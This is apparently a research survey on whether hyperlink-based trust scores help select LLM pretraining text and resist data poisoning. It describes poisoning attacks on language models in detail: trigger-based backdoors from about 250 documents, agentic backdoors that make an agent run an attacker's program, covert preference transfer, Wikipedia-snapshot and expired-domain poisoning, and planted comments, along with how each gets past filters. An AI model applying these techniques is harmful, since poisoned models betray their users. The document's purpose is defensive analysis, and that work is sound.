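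Neither TrustRank nor a link-only network can rate a new site without links. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rate sites mainly from their articles and withhold the site's name. A language model checks each article for false claims, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and a decision tree combines the results, giving more weight to recent articles. On 300 sites, 30 of them newer than the language model, the method assigned 95% to the correct one of five levels of factual accuracy using only the fact-check results. But it had about 84 articles per site, and it finds the evidence for its fact checks through Google Search. Its verdicts therefore depend partly on how well Google keeps manipulated pages out of its search results.

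## Training runs and crawl simulations that use link scores

The tests described so far compared link scores with labels people gave to sites. To find out whether link scores lead to a better language model, researchers have to train a model on text selected by link score and test it. Three studies did this between 2024 and 2026, and a fourth simulated crawls and judged the fetched pages with quality classifiers. In the training runs, preferring well-linked pages produced slightly worse models than choosing pages at random.

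### Pages one click from a chosen source

Two well-known training corpora used links in a much simpler way than TrustRank. One was WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. It contained pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). Reddit was in effect the only seed, trust reached only the pages it linked to directly, and users' votes decided which links counted.

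Meta used links less directly for its first LLaMA model in 2023. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random web pages, and discarded the Common Crawl pages that the classifier did not label as references.

An attacker would have needed a link on Reddit and a few upvotes to get a page into WebText. LLaMA's filter used links only to choose the examples its classifier learned from, so a page with no links to it could pass if its text resembled that of pages Wikipedia cites.

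Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several classifiers of this kind in *DataComp-LM*, the project behind the DCLM corpus. They used each classifier to select the top 10% of documents, then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on those documents. They scored the models on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect performance.

The model scored 34.7 when the classifier's good examples came from OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText. It scored 35.7 with Wikipedia articles as the examples and 41.0 with the researchers' own choice of instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations. The same training setup scored 38.3 without any classifier, so selecting text that resembled Reddit-linked pages was worse than not using a classifier. But these models learned from pages that only resembled the examples, so the result doesn't show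 that Reddit-linked pages are poor training text. It also doesn't test LLaMA's filter, which learned from pages that Wikipedia cites, not from Wikipedia's own articles.

### PageRank does not find better training text

Li and colleagues also tested PageRank directly. They looked up each document's host in Common Crawl's host graph, left out hosts that were missing and sorted the remaining documents into five groups by PageRank. They then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens from each group, and another on a random sample from all five. These are the scores on the same 22 tasks:

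| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Random sample from all groups | 27.8 |
| Group 1 (highest PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Group 2 | 27.3 |
| Group 3 | 26.6 |
| Group 4 | 26.3 |
| Group 5 (lowest PageRank) | 27.1 |

The researchers don't state the order of the groups in these results, but they report the same 26.1 elsewhere for the top 20% by PageRank, so group 1 must have the highest PageRank.

No group did better than the random sample, but this could be due to chance. If PageRank made no difference and scores varied only by chance, the random sample would still come first among six models one time in six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between training runs. The random sample may also have done better because it was more varied than any single group. The results show more clearly that scores don't rise with PageRank. The group with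 the lowest PageRank scored a point higher than the group with the highest.

All the documents had already passed rules that remove spam and duplicates, so PageRank had less spam left to remove than it would in a raw crawl. But a developer would normally apply such rules, so this is a realistic test of what a link score adds.

In a separate comparison of seven filters, keeping the top 20% by PageRank produced the worst model. It scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 for unfiltered data and 30.2 for the best text classifier. The loss of about 1.5 points is a rough estimate of how much model performance a developer would lose by keeping only text from the best-linked hosts for security. The classifier gained 2.7 points, so using both filters might still produce a better model than using neither. However, Li and colleagues did not test the two together, and a link filter that removes four-fifths of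 the text leaves the classifier fewer good documents to choose from.

### Crawling by number of links did worse than random order

Link scores could also influence the corpus earlier, when the crawler decides what to fetch. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated this on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each simulated crawler started from 10,000 random pages, followed links to find more, and fetched pages in batches of 10,000 until it had 20 million.

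The crawlers differed only in which of the discovered pages they fetched first. One chose the pages with the most incoming links, which Yu and colleagues used as a substitute for PageRank because the two are closely related. Another chose at random. The third, Craw4LLM, chose the pages that the DCLM quality classifier scored highest. The researchers then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection and compared it with a model trained on an ideal selection, a random sample from the 10% of all 900 million pages that the same classifier rated highest.

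| Pages fetched first | Score on 23 tasks | Share of ideal selection's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 15.6 | 69.5% |
| Random | 17.5 | 78.1% |
| Highest classifier score | 21.3 | 95.3% |
| Ideal selection | 22.4 | 100% |

Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, but the difference between crawling by links and crawling by classifier score is large. They found a weak negative correlation (−0.11) between a page's number of incoming links and its classifier score. One likely reason is that many of the most-linked pages are home, contact and login pages, which every page on a site links to and which contain little continuous text. A host-level score such as Common Crawl's would not have this problem, because links within a host don't count.

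When the crawlers fetched only the 20 million pages they needed, the model from the link-based crawl was 1.4 percentage points behind the model from the random crawl in average accuracy. When they fetched four times as many and the classifier chose the best 20 million, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. A developer who restricts a crawl by link score may therefore lose little quality if the permitted hosts contain much more text than the model needs.

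Craw4LLM also depends on links, though not on link counts. Yu and colleagues found that pages with high classifier scores tend to link to other high-scoring pages, and that the correlation persists two clicks away. The crawler can therefore find good pages by following links from good pages. It has to download every candidate before scoring it, but it still needed to download only 48% as many pages as the link-based crawler would have needed for an equally good model.

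Pezzuti, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Document Quality Scoring for Web Crawling*, found a similar correlation on 87 million popular English pages, using a model that estimates whether a page is relevant to at least one search query. They suggested that a crawler could therefore estimate a page's quality before fetching it, from the quality of the pages that link to it. Their simulated crawler did not rely on such estimates because it had access to the text of every page in advance. They also measured search results instead of training a language model.

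These correlations resemble approximate isolation, the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones, except that they concern quality rather than honesty. They suggest that links are more informative when the calculation starts from pages that a person or a program has already judged. PageRank and link counts don't use such judgements, so their poor results don't show whether TrustRank would select better text. But both studies used collections from a search engine's index, which probably contained little spam, and neither included anyone trying to exploit the correlation.

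### Central and peripheral hosts

The most detailed training experiments with link scores are by Badoni and colleagues. Their method, WebGraphMix, tests whether a model benefits from a deliberate mixture of text from well-connected and poorly connected hosts. Besides betweenness, the shortest-path measure, they used Katz centrality:

c(v) = η · Σ c(u) + τ

The sum runs over the hosts u connected to v, τ is a small score that every host receives, and η is a constant small enough to keep the total finite. Unlike in PageRank, a host doesn't divide its score among its links, so having more links doesn't reduce how much it passes through each one.

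The models had 1.4 billion parameters, were trained on 28 billion tokens with the DCLM training recipe, and were tested on 23 tasks. The averages are raw accuracies that include correct guesses, so they look higher than the rescaled scores above. In the table, WebOrganizer is a rival method that sorts text by topic and format and uses 512 small trial models to help set the share of each kind.

| Selection of training text | Average accuracy |
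|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% |
| Highest eigenvector centrality (substitute for PageRank) | 39.6% |
| Half from central hosts, half from peripheral hosts | 41.4% |
| WebOrganizer | 42.1% |
| Quality classifier | 42.3% |
| WebOrganizer and quality classifier | 43.4% |
| Central-peripheral mix and quality classifier | 43.8% |

Eigenvector centrality gives each host a score proportional to the total score of its neighbours. It resembles PageRank but has no random jumps, so testing it is not an exact test of PageRank. The result does agree with that of Li and colleagues.

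The even mix, which used betweenness, did better than random selection but worse than the text classifier. Mixtures with a quarter or three-quarters of the text from central hosts scored 40.5% and 41.0%. The gain of 1.6 points was uneven across the 23 tasks, which is a reason for caution in crediting it to links. More than half of it came from three tasks: a set of common-sense questions, a set of logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and a task of completing bracket sequences. The average gain on the other 20 tasks was 0.8 points.

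The common-sense task seems especially unstable. Accuracy was 24% with random data, 20% with a quarter of the text from central hosts, 32% with half and 34% with three-quarters. Some other tasks are very small. One has only 32 questions, so one more correct answer raises its score by three points.

The results for each kind of host on its own are more relevant to a trust filter, which would mostly favour central hosts:

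| Training text | Common sense | Comprehension | Knowledge | Reasoning | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 19.0 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| Central hosts (betweenness) | 56.7 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Peripheral hosts (betweenness) | 57.4 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Central hosts (Katz) | 56.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Peripheral hosts (Katz) | 57.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 20.2 | 40.2 | 40.5 |

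Text from peripheral hosts produced slightly better models than text from central hosts by both measures. Badoni and colleagues highlight the gain in knowledge, where text from peripheral hosts raised accuracy by 1.1 or 1.2 points over randomly chosen text. They suggest that obscure sites contain specialised facts that big sites lack. Their examples include a dance-film company's site and workshop material on sex education.

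The Katz result supports this explanation better than the betweenness result does. With Katz, accuracy rose on trivia questions, factual completions and school science questions. With betweenness, accuracy on the trivia questions fell slightly, and nearly half of the gain in knowledge came from logic puzzles, which are in the benchmark's knowledge category but don't test factual knowledge.

The advantage almost disappeared at a smaller scale. When 412-million-parameter models were trained on about 8 billion tokens, the best mixture scored 32.6%, random text 32.5%, and text from central hosts alone about 31%. Badoni and colleagues think larger models make better use of the mixture's variety, and that the benefit may keep growing with scale. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller models scored close to chance on many tasks.

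The gain from adding links to a quality classifier is also uncertain. At the larger scale, all 18 combinations that the researchers tried beat the classifier alone by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is encouragingly consistent. However, their conversion formula can leave raw betweenness scores with almost no influence. If that happened, the combined method selected mostly the same documents as the classifier alone, and the source of the gain is unclear.

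The combination rule may also not have worked as Badoni and colleagues intended. For peripheral hosts, they subtracted the quality score from the link score and kept the documents with the lowest results, which should have favoured high-quality documents. Yet the smaller models trained only on those documents scored about 30%, worse than with random text and well below the 34.5% achieved with the classifier alone.

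### A small sample of pages is a better guide than centrality

Roughly half of the variation in classifier scores lies between hosts, so identifying good hosts in advance could save a lot of crawling. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, simulated a crawl that could fetch only 10% of the pages in a sample and compared different orders for visiting the hosts.

An ideal crawler that already knew each host's share of high-quality pages collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many such pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected only 0.7 to 1.8 times as many as a random order. It did better than random with most classifiers, but worse with the DCLM classifier. It also reduced variety, since the fetched pages came from 223 top-level domains, such as .com or .pl, compared with 422 under random order.

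Language explains part of this weak result. The DCLM classifier was trained on English text, yet it gives non-English hosts much higher scores (median 0.29) than English ones (median 0.0005). The central hosts in the sample were apparently more often English, so they tended to get low scores. The rank correlation between harmonic centrality and the DCLM score was −0.083 across all hosts but +0.064 among English hosts alone. Another English-trained classifier had the opposite bias. A correlation between centrality and quality in a multilingual crawl may therefore mostly reflect how a classifier scores different languages.

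Ostendorff says this may also explain the earlier negative results. That explanation doesn't fit the Craw4LLM simulation well, because all 900 million pages in it were English. For the PageRank test in *DataComp-LM*, Ostendorff suggests that combining hosts from different top-level domains may have hidden a positive relationship within each one.

Harmonic centrality is only weakly related to quality scores. Among English hosts, its correlations with the scores from 12 classifiers ranged from 0.06 to 0.24. Ostendorff estimated that a perfect host-level signal could reach a correlation of about 0.9, given the number of documents available per host. Noise in the quality scores is therefore not the main reason the correlations are low; central hosts contain both good and bad pages.

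As an alternative, Ostendorff proposed fetching three pages from every host, scoring them with a classifier and then crawling the hosts with the best samples in full. The share of high-quality pages in a three-page sample had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share among the host's remaining pages. Sampling five pages raised this only to 0.57, and going beyond 15 to 20 pages added little. With a small crawl budget, the method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling all hosts to the same shallow depth. With larger budgets, this fell to 1.7 times. Crawling the most central hosts in full was hardly better than crawling all hosts equally.

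These simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so they don't show what a live crawler would find. Ostendorff also trained no models. Ostendorff points out that centrality could still help a crawler discover new sites, even if it is a weak indicator of their quality.

The actual crawl didn't favour good hosts either. Across 5.7 million hosts, the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost uncorrelated with the share of high-quality pages among them (−0.08). Ostendorff estimated that one crawl missed 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses were known. About 62% of them were on just 369,534 hosts, many of which belonged to news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

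Sampling a few pages from a host is a stronger alternative to link scores for selecting useful text than any the earlier experiments considered, but it would do little against poisoning. If an attacker's host had 10,000 well-written pages, 250 of them poisoned, a random sample of three would include no poisoned pages 93% of the time. Even a poisoned page in the sample might go undetected if it was well written.

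### No training run has tested TrustRank or spam mass

None of these experiments started from a vetted list of good sites, so an attacker could use fake sites to manipulate every link score they tested. No published training run appears to have selected text by TrustRank or spam mass, so nobody has measured how either would affect a model.

Replying to Bertasi (2025) in *Page Rank in 2025*, Nagel explained that Common Crawl's existing tools can compute TrustRank and Anti-TrustRank. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory is enough to process the domain graph. However, Nagel had difficulty finding seed lists that were clean enough for either method. Large legitimate domains may contain links to spam, and spam sites disappear so quickly that a list that works one month may not work the next.

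Common Crawl has since compared Anti-TrustRank with embeddings as spam detectors on its own graph. The embeddings represent each host as 128 numbers that a model learned from the links. Anti-TrustRank ranked spam better across most of the web, while the embeddings did especially well on difficult cases that Anti-TrustRank missed. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so combining them might catch more spam than either alone. Common Crawl didn't measure the effect on a language model.

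Some corpus builders start from chosen sites, but mainly to find more text on a subject. Mahara (2025), in *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl*, began with 20 trusted domains and used the web graph to find others with good material on cybersecurity. This is the closest published work to a seeded trust filter for training data. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on automating pretraining, describes a similar process on a larger scale, in which AI agents use links and search indexes to expand a small set of high-quality sites into a larger collection of sources, then try to fetch as much of each site as possible.

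The word "seed" doesn't always mean a vetted site. *Data Scout* (2026) has a language model write search queries on a topic and uses Google's top results as seeds. The system removes paywalled pages, social media and sites that forbid crawling, but these checks don't establish that a site is honest. An attacker's page could become a seed if it reached Google's top results for an obscure query.

Also, none of the experiments planted poison and checked how much of it survived. We can't infer this from benchmark scores, because a model could have a normal average score with or without the poison. In the Craw4LLM simulation, for example, 250 poison documents would have been only one in every 80,000 training documents.

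Selecting data in a way that improves benchmark results can also make poisoning easier. Suppose a developer has a pool of 200 billion tokens and wants 28 billion, close to the sizes in the WebGraphMix experiments. With random selection, each document has a 14% chance of inclusion, so an attacker needs to get about 1,800 documents into the pool for 250 to reach the model. If the developer instead takes half of the 28 billion tokens from central hosts and half from the least central quarter of the pool, a document on a host in that quarter has a 28% chance, and about 900 documents are enough. If the developer takes only the text with the lowest scores, nearly all of the attacker's documents could get in.

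Selecting only central hosts would exclude the obscure host entirely, and in the results of Badoni and colleagues it lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. But it might not keep attackers out. The four most central hosts that they list are facebook.com, google.com, youtube.com and linkedin.com, and most of these publish what their users post. An attacker could open an account there instead of building a site.

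## Poisoning experiments and what a source filter would have to stop

Researchers who study poisoning usually put poison documents straight into the training data, train a model and check whether it misbehaves. Their results show how many such documents a filter can miss before the poisoning works. A source filter would act earlier, when documents move from the web into the corpus. These experiments skip that step, but two other studies examined it.

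### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs that much. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through each corpus and ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

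Each poison document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poison documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

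The number of poison examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained open model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

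The figure of 250 documents comes from one simple attack on raw models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether that backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor. They also put the poison directly into the corpus, bypassing any filter that might have removed documents full of random tokens.

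### A filter has to reduce the count

If an attack's success depends on the number of poison documents, removing clean text doesn't help. Suppose a filter removes half of a corpus, including half of its 1,000 poison documents. The remaining 500 are still twice the 250 that the attack needs.

If n poison documents reach the filter and the model can tolerate T of them, the filter must remove at least this share of the poison:

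1 − T/n

With T = 100, the number of poisoned documents at which the attack failed, the filter must catch 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents, 99% of 10,000 or 99.9% of 100,000. Repeating text from trusted hosts during training makes the task harder, because the model then trains on any poison from those hosts several times.

The share still matters if the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

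Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Removing 90% of the corrupted text divides the damage by 10^a, which is 10 if a is 1. Halder and colleagues proved that a would normally be 2 if the loss depended smoothly on ε, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. Even an imperfect filter is useful against this kind of damage. An attacker would also need far more text than for a backdoor.

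More complicated backdoors also seem to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. It made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 documents, and all later training data was clean.

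The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could occur in a user's own file paths, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest agent, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts for the largest agent. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

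Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare trigger and one training run at each level:

| Poison documents | Share of training tokens | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| About 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

A filter that removed 90% of the poison would have cut the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. That is encouraging for an imperfect filter, but the attack still occasionally succeeded with 2,500 poisoned documents, and the researchers did not repeat this test with the much more effective ordinary trigger.

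Developers can't count on later training to remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that survived alignment training for three of four goals: denial of service, planting a belief and stealing prompts. The effects persisted less for the fourth goal, making models obey harmful requests.

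### Poison at an address the developer already trusts

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could poison a dataset without having to guess which pages its builder would collect. One uses lapsed domains and the other uses Wikipedia.

Several large image datasets contained only web addresses and captions, so each user had to download the images separately. If a listed domain expired, anyone could buy it and serve different images to later users. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

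Corpus builders usually take Wikipedia's text from periodic snapshots. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it permanently, even if a volunteer soon reverts the edit on the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, without obstacles such as blocked accounts, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined.

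The researchers did not poison anything themselves. They looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to attack two of the datasets, and found only a domain trader whose site returned advertisements instead of the original images.

In both attacks, the poison appears at an address the dataset's builder had already decided to include. A link score would not have helped, because Wikipedia keeps its rank during the minutes a false edit is online, and a lapsed domain keeps its incoming links until the owners of other sites remove them.

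Some of the weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a kind of fingerprint that lets a download tool reject a changed file. However, three datasets published after the researchers' first warning still had no hashes. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images collected for one dataset in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly.

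For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested processing articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back for a day to include corrections by trusted editors. They estimated that volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

A text corpus built from Common Crawl is less exposed to later changes because the archive stores the pages themselves. But whoever owns a domain on the day of the crawl supplies its text, and there is no earlier approved copy to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues wrote that any notion of which domains to trust in such a crawl is "ad-hoc at best". TrustRank would make that choice more systematic, although it also depends on someone's judgement about the seeds.

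### How often planted comments reach a corpus

An attacker can also post text in the public comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the inclusion probability of such text by multiplying the chances of passing each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

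Each probability after the first applies only to text that passed the earlier stages. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages in one of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in the archived pages with their own text. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3, an open corpus.

The extraction program kept 71.9% of the comments. Hand-written rules then let through 28.8% of the pages, language filters 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters passed 5.5%. The inclusion probability was therefore

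0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%.

The filters passed pages with their original comments 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones, so they did not specifically detect the planted text. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. This makes sense if the filters judge the page as a whole, because a short comment's survival then depends mostly on the rest of the page.

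Advertisements are another way to put text on someone else's page, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. The advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

The estimate for comments may be too high. The 3.4% includes every page on which the researchers detected comments, but in a separate, larger count, only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that an archived page doesn't show. Other developers' filters could let through more or less text than Dolma 3's.

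### Instruction tuning weakens planted opinions

Graf and colleagues also tested what such comments do to a model. They mixed short texts that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus, into ordinary web text and trained models of five sizes. They then measured how often each model found a statement more likely when it favoured the attacker's choice than when the names were swapped. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens:

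| Parameters | Raw model, 0.001% | Raw model, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The remaining effect in the two largest models may be noise, since clean models of different sizes differed by up to five points after tuning.

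Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their agents, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. The two teams measured different things. A fixed command after a trigger may be harder to unlearn than a mild preference between two companies, and an attack with 32 attempts succeeds more easily. Neither team trained a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how planted opinions would fare in the much larger models that companies sell.

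### What a trust filter would add

If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes about 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million. An attempt here means choosing a page at random, and most pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to place only about 6,300 comments.

Now suppose the developer adds a trust filter that removes 90% of the pages an attacker could reach. If k is the share of the attacker's chosen pages that pass the trust filter, the number of attempts becomes 250/(0.0013·k). Everything then depends on how the attacker chooses pages:

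| Trust filter and attacker's choice | k | Attempts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| No trust filter | 1 | 190,000 |
| Filter, pages chosen at random | 0.1 | 1.9 million |
| Filter, half the pages on trusted hosts | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Filter, all pages on trusted hosts | 1 | 190,000 |

The filter makes the attack ten times as expensive unless the attacker targets trusted hosts, in which case the cost doesn't rise. The attacker can choose these hosts without seeing the scores, because well-known sites with many links are likely to pass. The filter would still help somewhat if trusted hosts moderated comments more strictly than other hosts do, which seems plausible for some large sites, but Graf and colleagues did not measure how moderation varies with a host's standing.

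The figure of 250 documents also doesn't transfer well to comments, because the poison documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the inclusion test averaged fewer than 40 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. In the training runs on planted opinions, the smallest share of poison, 0.001%, came to about 520,000 tokens for the largest model. That is roughly 10,000 comments of this length, which would take seven to eight million attempts without a trust filter. Even at that share, little of the effect survived instruction tuning. For an attack of this size, a tenfold increase in effort might be a real obstacle, unless the attacker can confine the comments to trusted hosts.

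### Text filters miss subtle poison but catch careless poison

The best argument for judging data by its source is that some poison looks harmless even to a reader who knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one language model to admire a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer about 52,000 everyday requests as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to or praise the subject. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, yet other models fine-tuned on them became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as their favourite.

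The researchers tested ten defences that work on the data, plus a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. In one defence, a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked judged every example. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. The judges and the checks for unusual words each flagged at most 6% of the poison. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 44% of its answers, compared with 50% after random deletion.

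Some defences did weaken the attack. Paraphrasing cut mentions of Stalin, another of the four subjects, from 33% to 8%. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison completely stopped the Stalin attack in a smaller model, but not the attacks involving the other three subjects.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should combine records of where data came from with audits of the dataset and the finished model. That supports checking sources, but not necessarily through hyperlinks. They poisoned fine-tuning data, and in most tests every example was poisoned. Success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An outsider could hardly poison that share of a web corpus. A more realistic danger is a fine-tuning dataset from an unknown supplier, and links to the website that hosts it reveal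 little about who made it.

Text filters do better against clumsier poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although the training text never contained the two together. They wanted to give dataset owners a way to prove somebody had trained on their data. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and a search for the secret sequence would have found nothing. But the poison texts were mostly jumbled words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality. The researchers had not tried to make the texts look natural, so an attacker who did might get past the classifier.

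Many corpus builders now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which also removes some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase pages with planted text, gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues tested survived in 1.2% of pages, while claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

A source filter would therefore add the most protection against poison written as fluent prose. The more successful poison in the agent experiments was of this kind and looked like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues recommend favoring trusted sources, but they don't expect any filter to catch all poison. They also advise checking an agent's commands before they run.

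### Which threats link trust can see

How much a link score helps depends mainly on who controls the address where the poison appears:

| Location of the poison | What the link score reflects | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A site the attacker built | The few links, if any, that the attacker has obtained | Quality classifiers, spam lists |
| A lapsed domain the attacker bought | Links that the previous owner earned | Checks for a change of owner |
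| A page on someone else's site | The reputation of the whole host | Moderation, removal of comments |

Link trust works best against sites that the attacker built, because they have no trust until legitimate sites link to them. Some propaganda networks have gotten such links, but the number and position of the links limit the total trust the attacker's sites can have. The amount of poison this would stop is hard to estimate, because neither Carlini and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues measured how often pages on an attacker's own site enter a corpus today.

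Link trust favours an attacker who buys a lapsed domain, because the score belongs to the address and the new owner takes over the trust the old owner earned. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains where both the content and the owner had changed. A corpus builder could use the same two signals and ignore any link older than the change. Common Crawl's host graph doesn't record the age of links, so the builder would have to work it out from the archived pages.

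A host score can't separate a site owner's writing from text an attacker posts on the same site. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately during extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to find newly added text. Deleting all comments would be the simplest protection, but a rule that also removed forum posts would discard text like the Reddit explanations that the DCLM classifier scores highly.

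A page-level graph can help if the attacker also plants links, as the spammers on hacked Korean sites did. But a comment that only recommends one vaccine over another contains no link for this method to use.

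## How spammers and propaganda networks acquire links in practice

Link trust protects a corpus only if links from legitimate sites are hard for attackers to get. Spammers have sought such links since search engines began to count them. Search engines responded with new rules, and spammers moved to practices the rules didn't yet cover. More recently, a network of pro-Kremlin news sites has gained links from Wikipedia and news outlets, and Common Crawl has archived tens of thousands of the network's pages.

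### Links that nobody meant as a recommendation

TrustRank assumes that the owner of a page chose its links and meant them as recommendations. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) describes several kinds of link that the owner never chose. Even a careful moderator may miss a comment link attached to a transparent image one pixel wide. Some sites publish logs of where their visitors came from, and spammers have faked visits to make these logs automatically link to their pages. Some web directories accept links from users, which can be a problem for TrustRank because its developers used directories to shortlist seeds.

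Spammers also build honey pots, which are useful pages that attract links and contain hidden links to spam sites. The links to these pages are genuine recommendations, and the pages may deserve them. The mistake is to assume that a useful page links only to other good pages. A poisoner might not need the hidden links, since they could put the false claim in the useful page itself.

Site owners place paid links by choice, but they do it for money. Google's spam policies forbid buying or selling links to influence rankings, including sending someone a product in exchange for a link. Google allows paid links if the site tags them as sponsored or as links that search engines shouldn't count. Common Crawl's public graph doesn't record these tags, so a trust filter built on it would treat a declared advertisement as an endorsement. It also couldn't detect undeclared ones.

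### Names that change hands

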